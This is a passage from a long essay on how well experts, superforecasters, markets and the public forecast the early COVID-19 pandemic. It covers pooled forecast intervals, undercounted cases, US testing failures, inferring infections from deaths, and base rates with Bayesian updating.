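The longest series of expert forecasts from this period is American. *COVID19 expert survey* (McAndrew and Reich, 2020) lists 13 weekly rounds, from 18–20 February to 11–12 May. McAndrew and Reich invited 72 researchers who build or interpret models of infectious disease, and 41 took part, with 15 to 22 in each round. At the start of each week, the experts forecast how many confirmed cases the United States would have by the end of the week.

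McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, combined experts' forecasts and scored them. In the first four rounds, the combined median was on average 51% too low, even though the experts were forecasting only five or six days ahead. In the other nine, the average error was 2.5%, but overestimates and underestimates cancel in that average, so the errors in some weeks may have been larger. The experts began receiving feedback on their earlier forecasts on 9 March.

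The ranges did much better than the medians. All 13 of the combined 90% intervals contained the outcome, though a calibrated 90% interval should miss about one time in ten. McAndrew and Reich thought this suggested that the intervals were perhaps too wide, but the evidence is weak, because 13 perfectly calibrated intervals would all contain the outcome about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25).

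The experts forecast the whole year more accurately than the coming week. In mid-March, when the United States had recorded fewer than 100 deaths, their combined forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of 2020 and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The year-end count was 336,802. A computational model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

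Across five rounds, the median forecast for deaths ranged from 150,000 to slightly more than 250,000. Every median was too low, but every interval contained the true number. Some intervals were very wide. The one from 16 March started at 6,000 deaths, far fewer than an ordinary American flu season causes.

The gap between the weekly and yearly forecasts makes sense. Deaths over a year depend mainly on how far the virus spreads and how deadly it is, which modellers study professionally, while the following Sunday's confirmed case count depends heavily on how many tests laboratories run.

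McAndrew and Reich acknowledge that they had only 48 questions with checkable answers, that they changed the question format during the study, and that their volunteers may not represent the whole profession.

### How a pool can be right when most of its members are wrong

On 16 and 17 March, in the fifth round, 18 experts also forecast the number of confirmed American cases on 29 March. Their average forecast was about 20,000. The actual number was 122,653, about six times as many, and only three of the 18 gave a worst case that high, according to the British online magazine UnHerd. McAndrew and Reich's database later gave 139,061 for the same date, based on a different count, but the worst cases of 15 of the 18 experts were still too low.

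The following week the experts made a new forecast for the same date and came much closer, with 117,000, according to the American political blog Hot Air (2020). The blog suggested that they had underestimated the growth in testing, from 10,000–15,000 tests a day to about 100,000.

It may seem odd that 15 of 18 experts could miss in a round where the combined forecast for the coming Sunday still held the answer. Part of the explanation is that 29 March was a week further away. The rest lies in how McAndrew and Reich combined the forecasts. They used a linear pool, which averages the probabilities that the experts give to each possible outcome x:

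pooled probability of x = (p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + pₙ(x)) / n

where n is the number of experts. Averaging probabilities is different from averaging best guesses. If one expert is certain of 10 and another is certain of 100, the average guess is 55, which neither believes. The pool puts half its probability on 10 and half on 100.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 15 of 18 experts spread their probability evenly between 5,000 and 40,000 cases, and the other three spread theirs evenly between 20,000 and 220,000. If 120,000 cases then occur, the 15 experts gave that outcome no chance. But the pooled forecast, which averages all 18, still gave an 8.3% chance of more than 120,000 cases, because the other three make up a sixth of the pool and put half their probability above that number.

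The pool's 90% interval leaves out the top 5% of the probability, so it extends to 160,000 and includes the outcome. Its 80% interval leaves out the top 10%, so it ends at 100,000 and excludes the outcome. The pool's median is about 26,000, which is far too low.

Something like this seems to have happened in the real survey. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, looked up the 80% intervals that the American team published from the same round. The interval for 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180 cases, but the actual count was 33,404. The interval for 29 March, 10,500 to 81,500, also missed the actual count. Yet McAndrew and Reich's 90% interval for 22 March included it. If the team computed both intervals in the same way, the 22 March count fell between their upper limits, in a small part of the distribution that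 came from a few pessimists.

A pool is therefore wide when its members disagree, even if each of them is too confident. That is an advantage, because disagreement among informed people is a sign that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. But a pool can't cover an outcome that none of its members considered, and its width depends on who answers the survey. Without the three pessimists in the example, the pool's range would have ended at 40,000.

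The pooled forecast also ranked in the more accurate half of the forecasts on 36 of 44 questions, though it was seldom the best. Weighting the experts by past performance didn't help much, because hardly any of them were consistently better than the rest.

For the first five weekly forecasts, the typical expert did worse than what McAndrew and Reich call an unskilled forecaster, which spreads probability evenly between the lowest and highest values that any expert proposed. The name is a little unfair to the experts, because the benchmark takes its range from their forecasts, and an ordinary person wouldn't know that range. The experts did worse because they put too much probability on the values they favoured.

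### British experts and the public in April

Recchia and colleagues ran a survey between 7 and 12 April 2020, with a few late replies. They recruited 140 British experts through social media, including 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians and 19 epidemiologists, some of whom held more than one role. They asked the experts and 2,086 members of the public the same four questions. Everyone gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

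| Question (to the end of 2020) | Median, experts | Median, public | Outcome | Experts whose range held it | Public whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, world | 10 | 50 | 4.6 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

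Well-calibrated ranges would have contained the correct answer about 75% of the time, or for three of the four questions. On average, the experts' ranges contained 1.8 of the four answers and the public's contained 0.5. Members of the public who did well on a numeracy test did better than the rest but still worse than the experts.

The table shows that the two groups made different mistakes. The experts had a good idea of how deadly the virus was in Britain but underestimated how many people would catch it. The public thought it was several times deadlier than it was, but most of their error was in the spread. Their median guess was that about one person in 270 would be infected. The true figure was 25 times higher, nearer one in ten.

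Recchia told CIDRAP, the infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, that these were quick guesses by people who didn't necessarily work on COVID-19 (*Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's*). The survey doesn't measure the accuracy of the advisers who briefed ministers. Participants also gave their best estimate before their range, which tends to produce ranges that are too narrow. Anyone who underestimated infections would probably underestimate deaths too, so the study is closer to two independent tests than four.

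Forecasters have also been overconfident when they overestimated an outbreak. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak in which only 37% came within 50% of the true number of deaths, and four out of seven "best case" scenarios were worse than what happened. Forecasters overestimated Ebola and underestimated COVID-19, and their ranges were too narrow in both cases.

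There is some evidence that practised amateurs can match specialists. Recchia and colleagues mention a comparison in which Metaculus users outperformed infectious disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. The specialists did a little better, though, at forecasting the number of American deaths in 2020. In early May, their median forecast was 256,000, with an 80% interval from 118,000 to 1.2 million, while the Metaculus median was 197,000, with an interval from 120,000 to 460,000. Both medians were too low, but the actual number fell within both intervals.

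Tetlock said in June 2020, as quoted in Penn Today, that the experts had been "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger" but might be slower to adapt afterwards. The mid-March deaths forecast fits his point about warning. But his own superforecasters had also been slow to adapt in early March.

### What share prices can show

In the Slate Star Codex essay *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander compared the superforecasters' 3% forecast with the stock market, which he called "a giant coordinated attempt to predict the economy". Since both had missed the pandemic, he concluded that its scale was very hard to predict in mid-February. He put the market's record high on 12 February and thought that prices did not really plummet until mid-March.

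The Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies peaked on 12 February, but the broader S&P 500 closed at its record of 3,386.15 on 19 February, according to Wieczner (2020) in Fortune. S&P Global, which publishes the index, reported that it then lost 10% within six trading days. So investors had reacted strongly by the end of February, about two weeks before WHO used the word "pandemic". On 12 March the S&P 500 fell 9.51%, its worst day since 1987. By 23 March it was down nearly 34%, the quickest fall of that size on record, according to Fortune (2020).

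Investors were thus about a month behind the specialists who in late January already expected global spread. But share prices are a poor measure of how likely people think a pandemic is, because they depend on expected profits over many years and in every scenario, on interest rates, and on what governments may do.

Suppose investors believed that a severe pandemic would cut share prices by a third. If they thought it had a 10% chance, prices should fall by about 3%, which a week of good company results could hide. At a 50% chance, they should fall by about 17%. A record high on 19 February is therefore hard to square with investors who thought a severe pandemic likely. But we can't tell from it whether they put the chance at 1% or 10%, which is a large difference for a government deciding whether to buy masks and test kits.

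Stock prices are also an unreliable forecast of infections because they move for other reasons. On 9 March the market had its worst day since 2008, partly because of the virus and partly because Saudi Arabia had set off a crash in oil prices. In August the S&P 500 reached a new record while the pandemic was still under way, after huge support from Congress and the Federal Reserve.

Comparing companies is more informative than looking at the index. *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (Wagner and Ramelli, 2020) found that some sophisticated investors appear to have started pricing in the virus in the first part of January. American firms that relied on Chinese suppliers or customers lost value, while health care firms did relatively well. In the published version, Ramelli and Wagner (2020) found that heavy debts and low cash reserves began to lower share prices only as the virus spread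 to Europe and the United States.

That order suggests that investors at first saw the outbreak as a problem for trade with China. They noticed it early but, like many of the forecasters, misjudged where it would go.

### Which forecasts failed, and how

| Forecast | Centre | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, early March, WHO cases by 20 March | Reasonable | Far too narrow |
| Metaculus, early February, deaths in 2020 | Far too low | Wide, with little weight near the answer |
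| Metaculus, 1 March, cases outside China next day | Good | Good |
| US expert pool, first four weekly forecasts | About half the true count | Held the outcome |
| US expert pool, other nine weekly forecasts | Good on average | Held the outcome |
| US expert pool, deaths in 2020 | Too low | Held the outcome |
| Individual US experts, 16–17 March, cases by 29 March | Too low by a factor of six | Too narrow for 15 of 18 |
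| UK experts, April, deaths in 2020 | Too low by a factor of 2.5 | Too narrow for 64% |

The table has no row for share prices because they were not forecasts of cases or deaths. It also omits the two questions whose maximum answer proved too low, because their scales hid the centre of the forecasts.

Forecasters' best estimates improved when they had frequent feedback and predicted only a short time ahead. The ranges around those estimates stayed too narrow unless forecasters pooled the views of people who disagreed or deliberately widened their ranges. Tom Liptay, one of the most highly rated superforecasters, deliberately gave a wide range on 25 March, when the United States recorded its 1,000th death. UnHerd reports that he gave an 80% chance that the death toll on 13 April would be between 3,000 and 50,000, with a best estimate of 12,000. The toll was 22,108, nearly twice his best estimate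 but well inside his range.

A range that wide is hard to use for a hospital deciding how many ventilators to order. It is still more useful than a precise number that is wrong by a factor of six, because it shows that 50,000 deaths are possible.

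## Case counts that ran behind the epidemic

Nearly every forecast in February and March 2020 started from the reported case count, which was too low and lagged behind infections. A person entered that count only after catching the virus, falling ill (typically five or six days later, if at all), feeling bad enough to see a doctor, qualifying for a test, testing positive, and having the result reach the health authority. Each step took time and left some people out.

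In *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2020) estimated what share of infections went unreported in China between 10 and 23 January, just before the Wuhan lockdown, and how long confirmation took. They fitted a model of 375 cities, linked by travel data from mobile phones, to the official case counts. They estimated that only 14% of infections were ever reported, and infection rates among foreigners evacuated from Wuhan supported that figure. People became infectious nearly four days after infection, and their cases were confirmed about nine days later, so newly confirmed cases reflected infections about 13 days old.

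The share of true infections that appear in the reported count is called the ascertainment rate. In a growing epidemic it depends on both losses:

ascertainment rate = share ever confirmed × 2^(−L/D)

where L is the delay from infection to confirmation and D is the doubling time. If infections double every four days, they multiply about ninefold in 13 days. Even if nobody dropped out, the count would show only a ninth of infections to date. With 14% ever confirmed, it shows about 1.6%.

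Tomas Pueyo, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, showed the delay in an essay of 10 March that tens of millions of people read and Rappler (2020) reposted. He used Chinese data that sorted patients by the day their symptoms began. By 22 January Hubei had diagnosed 444 people, but about 12,000 of the people it eventually diagnosed were already ill. Pueyo called these the "true" cases, but the actual number was higher, because neither figure includes people who were never diagnosed. Because of the delay, official daily cases also kept rising for 12 days after the number of people falling ill each day had peaked.

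### Few cases or few tests

Outside China, testing rules kept most infected people out of the case counts. Most countries tested only people who had symptoms and a travel link to China. In the United States, until 27 February, CDC guidance gave priority to people who had travelled from an affected area or had contact with a known case. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* (Bedford, Greninger and colleagues, 2020) reports that all 59 cases confirmed in the country between 19 January and 27 February had such a link.

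The list was weaker evidence against local spread than it seemed, because doctors did not routinely test patients without a travel link or a known contact. It would have looked much the same if the virus had been spreading locally for weeks. "If you don't look, you won't find cases," the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told ProPublica. ProPublica also reported that in late February, doctors at the University of California, Davis asked on admission whether a patient might have COVID-19, but the test came nearly a week late because the patient had not been to China.

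The country could not have looked much harder for cases at the time, because its test didn't work. The CDC had designed its own instead of adopting the one WHO distributed. When state laboratories tried the kits in early February, many got positive results from samples that contained no virus. The CDC's later investigation, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, found that one of the test's three components had become contaminated with synthetic viral material and that two ingredients in another reacted with each other.

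*CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the US health department's inspector general, describes how this failure could happen. The lead laboratory was a research group of two or three scientists with a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year. On 15 January its head asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. Under pressure to hurry, another CDC laboratory made the test ingredients at the same time as the viral material for checking them, which it would normally have avoided. The CDC then shipped the kits before it had finished quality control.

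Until 26 February, only the CDC and six state laboratories were testing patients. Hospitals could have made their own tests, but the declaration of a public health emergency required them to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An FDA reviewer asked Alexander Greninger, who ran a laboratory at the University of Washington, to show that his test wouldn't react to SARS, a virus nobody had seen in years. The recommended supplier needed one to two months to provide a sample.

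The United States had run only 426 tests by 25 February and 8,554 by 9 March, when South Korea was running more than that every day, according to The BMJ. The CDC had also stopped publishing how many people it had tested. On 4 March, when the United States had about 150 known cases and 11 deaths, two journalists at The Atlantic asked every state how many people it had tested. They wanted to know whether the case count was low because few people were sick or because few had been tested, and they found that very few had been tested. They describe this in *Why the Pandemic Experts Failed* (2021), reprinted by Nextgov.

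On 14 February, the CDC announced an early-warning testing system for five cities, but it had not started two weeks later. Such a system would have found the outbreak despite false positives, because it can retest the few positives it gets. Mark Pandori, director of Nevada's public health laboratory, reasonably warned that more testing produces more false results. If 1% of patients with a cough have the virus and a test wrongly flags another 1%, half the positives are false.

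Poor testing also distorted the apparent speed of the epidemic. If testing detects a constant share of infections, the count is too low but doubles at the right pace. In February the American share was falling, because infections multiplied while the number of tests barely changed. Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States*, estimated that health authorities were detecting about 1.5% of symptomatic local infections on 24 February and nearly 18% by 12 March. Both estimates have very wide ranges, but the share fell and then rose, so the reported count grew more slowly than infections in February and faster in March.

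### Counting cases that left Wuhan

A forecaster could get round bad testing by using a number that did not depend on it, as Imperial did on 17 January with the three cases found abroad. To get their 1 in 574 chance, p, that a case in Wuhan would turn up overseas, Imai and colleagues assumed that the city's airport served 19 million people, that 3,301 passengers a day flew abroad, and that a case took ten days from infection to detection:

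p = (3,301 / 19,000,000) × 10 ≈ 0.00174

The resulting estimate was 1,723 cases, with a 95% range of 427 to 4,471, when Wuhan had confirmed 41. It covered only people ill enough to need hospital care, so total infections would have been higher.

The estimate rested on only three cases abroad, so it was too rough to distinguish 1,000 total cases from 4,000. Assuming that the airport served only the city's 11 million people lowered it to 996, and adding one more case abroad raised it to 2,298. Imperial also assumed that infected people travelled as often as everyone else. If wealthy people flew more and caught the virus more, the true number was lower. But the range in Imperial's most conservative scenario started at 190 cases, over four times the 44 then confirmed worldwide, so the method could still rule out a total of 41.

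Imperial's next report, *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (2020), estimated 4,000 cases by 18 January. Imperial warned against inferring that the outbreak had doubled in six days. More exported cases had come to light, partly because earlier ones had been confirmed late, and the two estimates were too imprecise to give a growth rate.

### Working back from deaths

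Deaths are harder to miss than infections, so they give a second way round the testing problem. Someone who dies of COVID-19 today caught it weeks ago. If 1% of infected people die, one death suggests that about 100 people caught the virus at around the same time, and their number has been doubling since:

infections now = (deaths / fatality rate) × 2^(delay / doubling time)

With one death, a fatality rate of 1%, a delay of 18 days and a doubling time of four days, this is 100 × 2^4.5, or about 2,300 infections. The answer is very sensitive to the inputs:

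| Fatality rate | Days from infection to death | Doubling time (days) | Infections implied by one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 3 | 6,400 |
| 1% | 18 | 4 | 2,300 |
| 1% | 18 | 5 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 17.3 | 6.2 | 700 |
| 0.68% | 23 | 4 | 7,900 |

The fourth row has the values Pueyo used in his essay, where he rounded the result up to 800. The last row uses the fatality rate and delay from *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys*, a later study of American data.

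Chance adds more uncertainty than the table shows, because the first person to die might have been the fifth person infected or the five-hundredth. In *Inferring the number of COVID-19 cases from recently reported deaths*, Jombart, van Zandvoort and colleagues (2020) ran 25,000 simulations for each set of assumptions. When each case infected two others and 2% of cases died, one death implied a median of 276 cases, with a 95% range of 5 to 5,694. They still concluded that a country whose first known cases were mostly deaths would struggle to contain the virus by tracing contacts.

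Clustered deaths cause a different problem, since they do not each represent a separate chain of infections. Washington State had 22 deaths by 10 March, which on Pueyo's figures implied about 16,000 infections. But 19 of the deaths came from a single cluster, and when he counted them as one, the estimate fell to about 3,000, compared with an official count of 140.

The simple formula holds up fairly well for the whole country. By 12 March, 39 people had died of infections caught in the United States. Assuming a 1% fatality rate, 18 days from infection to death and a doubling time of four days, that implies about 88,000 infections. The more detailed model by Perkins and colleagues had a median of about 109,000, against 1,514 reported local cases. Its 95% range ran from 1,000 to 14 million, but it put the chance of more than 10,000 infections at over 80%. It also implied that about 830 more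 people would die from infections that had already happened, again with a very wide range. The 39 deaths so far were therefore perhaps a twentieth of the deaths that the government could no longer prevent by stopping the spread.

### Hidden spread in Washington State

Genetic sequencing provided direct evidence of infections that testing had missed. The first confirmed American case was a man who returned to Washington State from Wuhan on 15 January. Health workers followed up his contacts and found no further infections. On 28 February, the state found a case with no travel history, and researchers in Seattle sequenced the virus overnight.

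The virus picks up about two mutations a month as it spreads, so comparing genomes shows roughly how long ago two infections shared an ancestor. The new genome closely resembled the January patient's, with a few extra mutations, about as many as five or six weeks of spread would produce. On 29 February the researchers suggested that his infection might have started a chain of infections that had gone unnoticed since, though they acknowledged that someone else could have brought in a similar virus.

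Bedford and colleagues later analysed 455 virus genomes collected in Washington State up to 15 March. Of these, 384 belonged to one family, whose common ancestor they dated to about 2 February (range 22 January to 10 February). This family doubled about every 3.4 days. They concluded that the virus had been circulating around Seattle for three to six weeks before anyone detected it in a person who had not travelled.

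Stored samples from a flu study provided a check that did not rely on genetics. None of the 5,270 samples from the first seven weeks of the year, up to 20 February, contained the virus. It first turned up in a sample from the next day, a week before the official discovery, and by 1 March about 1% of samples from people with respiratory illness contained it.

Later simulations made it unlikely that the first patient had started the Washington outbreak. *The emergence of SARS-CoV-2 in Europe and North America* (Worobey, Pekar and colleagues, 2020) simulated 1,000 outbreaks that began with him on 15 January, and none produced a viral family tree like the real one. In nearly all of them, for example, some patients carried viruses only one mutation away from his, but the early Washington samples contained no such viruses. A separate traveller probably brought the virus in around 1 February (range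 14 January to 15 February), so the follow-up of the first patient had probably worked.

The revision shortens the period of undetected spread to about four weeks. At a doubling time of 3.4 days, that is long enough for one infection to become about 300. The first account was partly mistaken, but it helped persuade Washington to adopt social distancing earlier than states such as New York.

Washington was unusual mainly because researchers there looked for undetected spread. Javan, Fox and Meyers (2023), in *Estimating the undetected emergence of COVID-19 in the US*, estimated that an American county with a single reported case by 16 March 2020 had on average a 71% chance of an undetected epidemic.

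### How much the experts thought they were missing

Modellers knew that the count was low. McAndrew and Reich's weekly surveys produced poor early forecasts of confirmed cases, but in seven of them they also asked experts what share of American infections had been confirmed, or how many infections there were in total. Between 2 March and 27 April, the median estimate of the share confirmed ranged from 6% to 16%, so the typical expert thought there were about 6 to 17 infections for every reported case.

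For early March, the experts' estimate was probably far too optimistic. Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave*, estimated that the United States had detected about 0.9% of its infections by 8 March, and Europe about 3.5%. Some of the later models that McAndrew and Reich reviewed put the American share as low as 0.1%. By the end of April, the estimates from the experts and the later models were much closer.

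Nobody observed the true number, and later estimates of it disagree. But the experts' answers matched the models available at the time, so the experts may have been repeating those models' errors. If so, the agreement between experts and models was weak evidence that either was right.

### Death rates that looked too high

Missed infections also made the virus look deadlier than it was. Testing found the sickest people first, and in many places only hospital patients counted as cases, as a physician noted in an article for the World Economic Forum (2020). Suppose 1,000 people catch the virus and ten die, a fatality rate of 1%. If the authorities find all ten deaths but only 250 infections, the rate appears to be 4%. At one point Washington State had three known cases and one death, an apparent rate of 33%.

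Another error worked in the opposite direction. Some of today's patients will die later, so dividing deaths so far by cases so far understates a disease's fatality rate, especially when cases are doubling every few days. In January nobody could be sure which error was larger, but it turned out to be the missed infections. One study that Perkins and colleagues drew on found a fatality rate of 5.65% for China as a whole but 0.86% outside Hubei, a gap too large for differences between patients to explain easily.

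Cautious people therefore had a sound reason to discount the early death rates. A reader of the effective altruist post on 50 million deaths argued that if there were 35 times as many infections as reported, the true death rate would be a thirty-fifth of the reported one, close to that of ordinary flu. The reader ignored deaths still to come, but the main point was correct.

The lower death rate was a poor reason to relax, though, because if three in four infections are missing, the death rate is a quarter as high but there are four times as many infections, which makes containment less likely. Redoing Woolhouse's calculation for Britain with a fatality rate of 1% instead of 4% still gives about 330,000 deaths in roughly a year, more than half the number of people who die there in a normal year.

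## Base rates and the choice of comparison

A reader who corrected the case counts and death rates in late January still had to decide how much weight to give to history. Most new diseases that alarm health officials never become severe pandemics, so ignoring that record would have led to a false alarm every few years. But anyone who relied on it alone missed COVID-19.

### The taxi-cab problem

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. Base-rate neglect means giving the base rate too little weight when judging a particular case. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the idea famous, partly through a puzzle they discuss in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (1981). A taxi hits someone at night and drives off. In that city, 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the taxi was blue, and tests show that the witness names either colour correctly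 80% of the time. How likely is it that the taxi was blue?

The answer is 41%, though most people say about 80%. In 100 such accidents, 15 would involve blue taxis, and the witness would correctly call 12 of them blue. The other 85 would involve green taxis, and the witness would wrongly call 17 of those blue. So the witness would say "blue" 29 times and be right in 12 of those cases.

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people often predict by resemblance, choosing the outcome that best matches their impression of the case and paying little attention to how common that outcome is. People don't always do this, and Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank wrote that the main question had become when and why they do.

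People give a base rate more weight when it seems to explain something, an effect that *Evidential impact of base rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1982) examines. If the puzzle says that the two companies are the same size but that green taxis have 85% of the accidents, people infer that the green drivers are reckless, and the typical answer falls to about 60%.

In early 2020, many forecasters started from a low base rate and barely changed their estimates as evidence arrived, an error psychologists call conservatism. Base-rate neglect is the opposite error, and it describes most forecasters poorly. People who neglect base rates overreact to striking evidence, such as a witness's report or the lockdown of a city of 11 million. Unlike people solving the puzzle, forecasters also had to choose which base rate to use.

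### Which past cases to count

The obvious comparisons in January 2020 were the disease scares of the previous two decades: SARS in 2003, H1N1 swine flu in 2009, MERS (another coronavirus) in 2012, Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2016. None of them killed as many people as some experts had feared. That month, one amateur forecaster predicted that the new virus would probably level off before it went global, because swine flu, SARS, Ebola and Zika had all fizzled out.

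Health officials similarly tried to balance their fears against the fact that most small outbreaks abroad don't become global threats, according to KFF Health News' *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus Until It Was Too Late*. Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist, told the outlet that experts also hesitated to predict a big pandemic for fear of seeming alarmist. Some may have sounded calmer in public than they felt as a result.

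Five harmless outcomes are weak evidence about how often scares become severe pandemics. If one scare in ten did, five in a row would be harmless 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If one in five did, the chance would still be 33%. The record makes it unlikely that half of all scares turn severe, but it can't reliably distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 20%. Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives an estimated rate of one in seven, or 14%.

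The base rate also depended on what the forecaster counted. Swine flu spread around the world, so the base rate was one in five for global spread but zero in five for mass deaths.

Many forecasters neglected the longer record of influenza pandemics, which occurred in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The 1918 pandemic killed perhaps 50 to 100 million people, and those of 1957 and 1968 killed about a million or more each. Four pandemics in the 102 years to 2019 imply a chance of about 4% a year, or 33% a decade. Metaculus users were an exception. In a question that closed on 1 January 2020, the day after Wuhan announced its first cases, they put the chance of a major natural pandemic by 2026 at 36%, or about 7% a year over six years.

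The influenza record and the recent scares together give a rough starting probability that an alarm will lead to a severe pandemic. Influenza caused three severe pandemics in those 102 years, one every 34 years on average. If an alarm as serious as SARS or Zika comes every three and a half years, about one in ten leads to a severe pandemic. If forecasters also count lesser alarms, so that one comes every 20 months, the figure is about one in 20.

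These are guesses from very few cases. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, said in *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) that very large pandemics are so rare it is hard to estimate their rate or tell whether it is rising or falling. International travel and large herds of livestock raise the rate, while better medicine and sanitation lower it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he guessed that the risk had fallen.

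SARS may have been such a popular comparison because the new virus was also a coronavirus that had emerged in China and caused pneumonia. But those features don't determine whether health workers can stop an outbreak. A reader of the late-January effective altruist post *Concerning the Recent Wuhan Coronavirus Outbreak* objected that coronaviruses cause everything from the common cold to MERS, so there was little reason to expect this one to behave like SARS.

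The comparisons also led to conflicting estimates of the death rate. Another reader pointed out that the estimated fatality rate of swine flu was about 0.5% in July 2009 and later fell more than tenfold, while that of SARS started at 2% to 5% and ended above 10%. In late January the reported rate for the new virus was about 3%. Someone who expected it to change as the swine flu rate did would have cut it to below 0.3%, and someone who expected it to follow SARS would have at least doubled it. The true rate was about 1%.

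### Revising a base rate

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a starting probability, called the prior, when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the taxi puzzle it is 80/20, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 15 to 85 by 4 gives odds of 60 to 85, or a probability of 41%.

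Suppose that 5% of alarms become severe pandemics, and that the evidence available in late January 2020 was 20 times likelier to appear in an outbreak that would become one than in an outbreak that would not. The evidence then raises the odds of a severe pandemic from 5 to 95 to 100 to 95, which is a probability of 51%. To see this in counts, consider 1,000 alarms, of which 50 become severe pandemics. If the evidence appears in 40 of those 50 and in 38 of the other 950, then 40 of the 78 alarms with that evidence, or 51%, become severe pandemics.

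Someone who looked only at the evidence would have taken odds of 20 to 1 and said 95%. That is base-rate neglect. Someone who looked only at the history would have stayed at 5%. The table shows how the answer changes with the prior and with the strength of the evidence:

| Prior | Evidence 5 times likelier | Evidence 20 times likelier | Evidence 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
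| 5% | 21% | 51% | 84% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% | 92% |
| 20% | 56% | 83% | 96% |

Forecasters who agreed about the virus could therefore disagree widely about the outcome if they had different outbreaks in mind. The table also helps interpret other people's estimates. Whitty's 10% estimate for the reasonable worst case on 29 January is consistent with a 5% prior only if the evidence was about twice as likely in that scenario as otherwise. His prior may have been lower, since the reasonable worst case was worse than many severe pandemics.

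### What the evidence was worth

The facts that raised the odds most in late January were the estimated R₀ of 2.6, signs of spread before symptoms, and cases in many countries.

The R₀ estimate was weaker evidence of a severe pandemic than it seemed. It ruled out a virus like MERS, which doesn't spread well enough between people to sustain an epidemic. But SARS had an R₀ of around 2 or more, and health workers stopped it. A high R₀ might be twice as likely in a severe pandemic as in an alarming outbreak that dies out.

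Spread before symptoms was stronger evidence, because it meant that isolating the sick, which had stopped SARS and Ebola, would not be enough. Influenza, which caused the last century's worst pandemics, also spreads before people feel ill. If this feature is five times as likely in a severe pandemic as in other outbreaks, it is stronger evidence than the other two facts combined.

By 31 January there were about 10,000 confirmed cases and 213 deaths worldwide, according to Windows on Theory's *Experts shmexperts* (2020), and the virus had reached more than a dozen countries. That was modest evidence, since SARS had reached more than two dozen, but it might justify another update by a factor of two.

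The factor of 20 in the example comes from multiplying 2 × 5 × 2. These values are illustrative guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the three facts are independent. They aren't quite, because a virus that spreads before symptoms is more likely to reach many countries. Forecasters also disagreed about whether the reports of early spread were right. Someone who doubted them might have used a factor of two instead of five, which would make the total 8 and raise a prior of 5% to 30%.

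Some evidence pointed the other way. Commenters on the effective altruist post noticed that infected travellers were hardly passing the virus on. Of 19 cases found outside China by 24 January, only one was known to have infected anyone else, a man who shared a hotel room with his son in Vietnam. Thailand had 14 cases, all from China, and still had no outbreak more than two weeks after the first case. One commenter was extremely sceptical of the high R₀ because SARS had caused much worse outbreaks abroad.

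If that pattern was half as likely in a coming pandemic as in a fizzle, it would reduce the 51% to 34%. The commenter later called the inference a mistake, having overlooked how unevenly the virus spread. Epidemiologists describe unevenness with a dispersion parameter, k, which is small when a few people cause most infections. In the standard model, the share of cases that infect nobody is

(1 + R/k)^(−k)

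where R is the average number of people each case infects. With R at 2.5 and k at 0.1, the share is 72%. If everyone were equally infectious it would be 8%. A handful of travellers who infected nobody was therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it looked, especially as health workers were isolating the cases they found.

### How far a simple inside view got

The outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases, and the inside view means forecasting from how the particular case works. In a Bayesian calculation, the outside view supplies the prior and the inside view much of the likelihood ratio.

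The case for a simple inside view is that it got the main question right in January. The R₀ estimate and the signs of early spread were enough to suggest that the virus would keep spreading unless something sharply reduced contacts. Nearly two years after *Concerning the Recent Wuhan Coronavirus Outbreak*, its main author still thought that forecasts should start from the outside view, but argued that some people used the term to rationalise not wanting to predict something weird. The author also thought that most of those who expected no disaster had no model of the epidemic.

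One commenter's inside-view forecast badly overestimated the spread of COVID-19. Cases had been doubling about twice a week, and the commenter calculated that even one doubling a week would infect half the world by June. The arithmetic was correct, since 18 doublings turn 15,000 cases into 3.9 billion, and 18 weeks from the start of February is early June. The forecast was wrong because people and governments cut contacts once the epidemic arrived.

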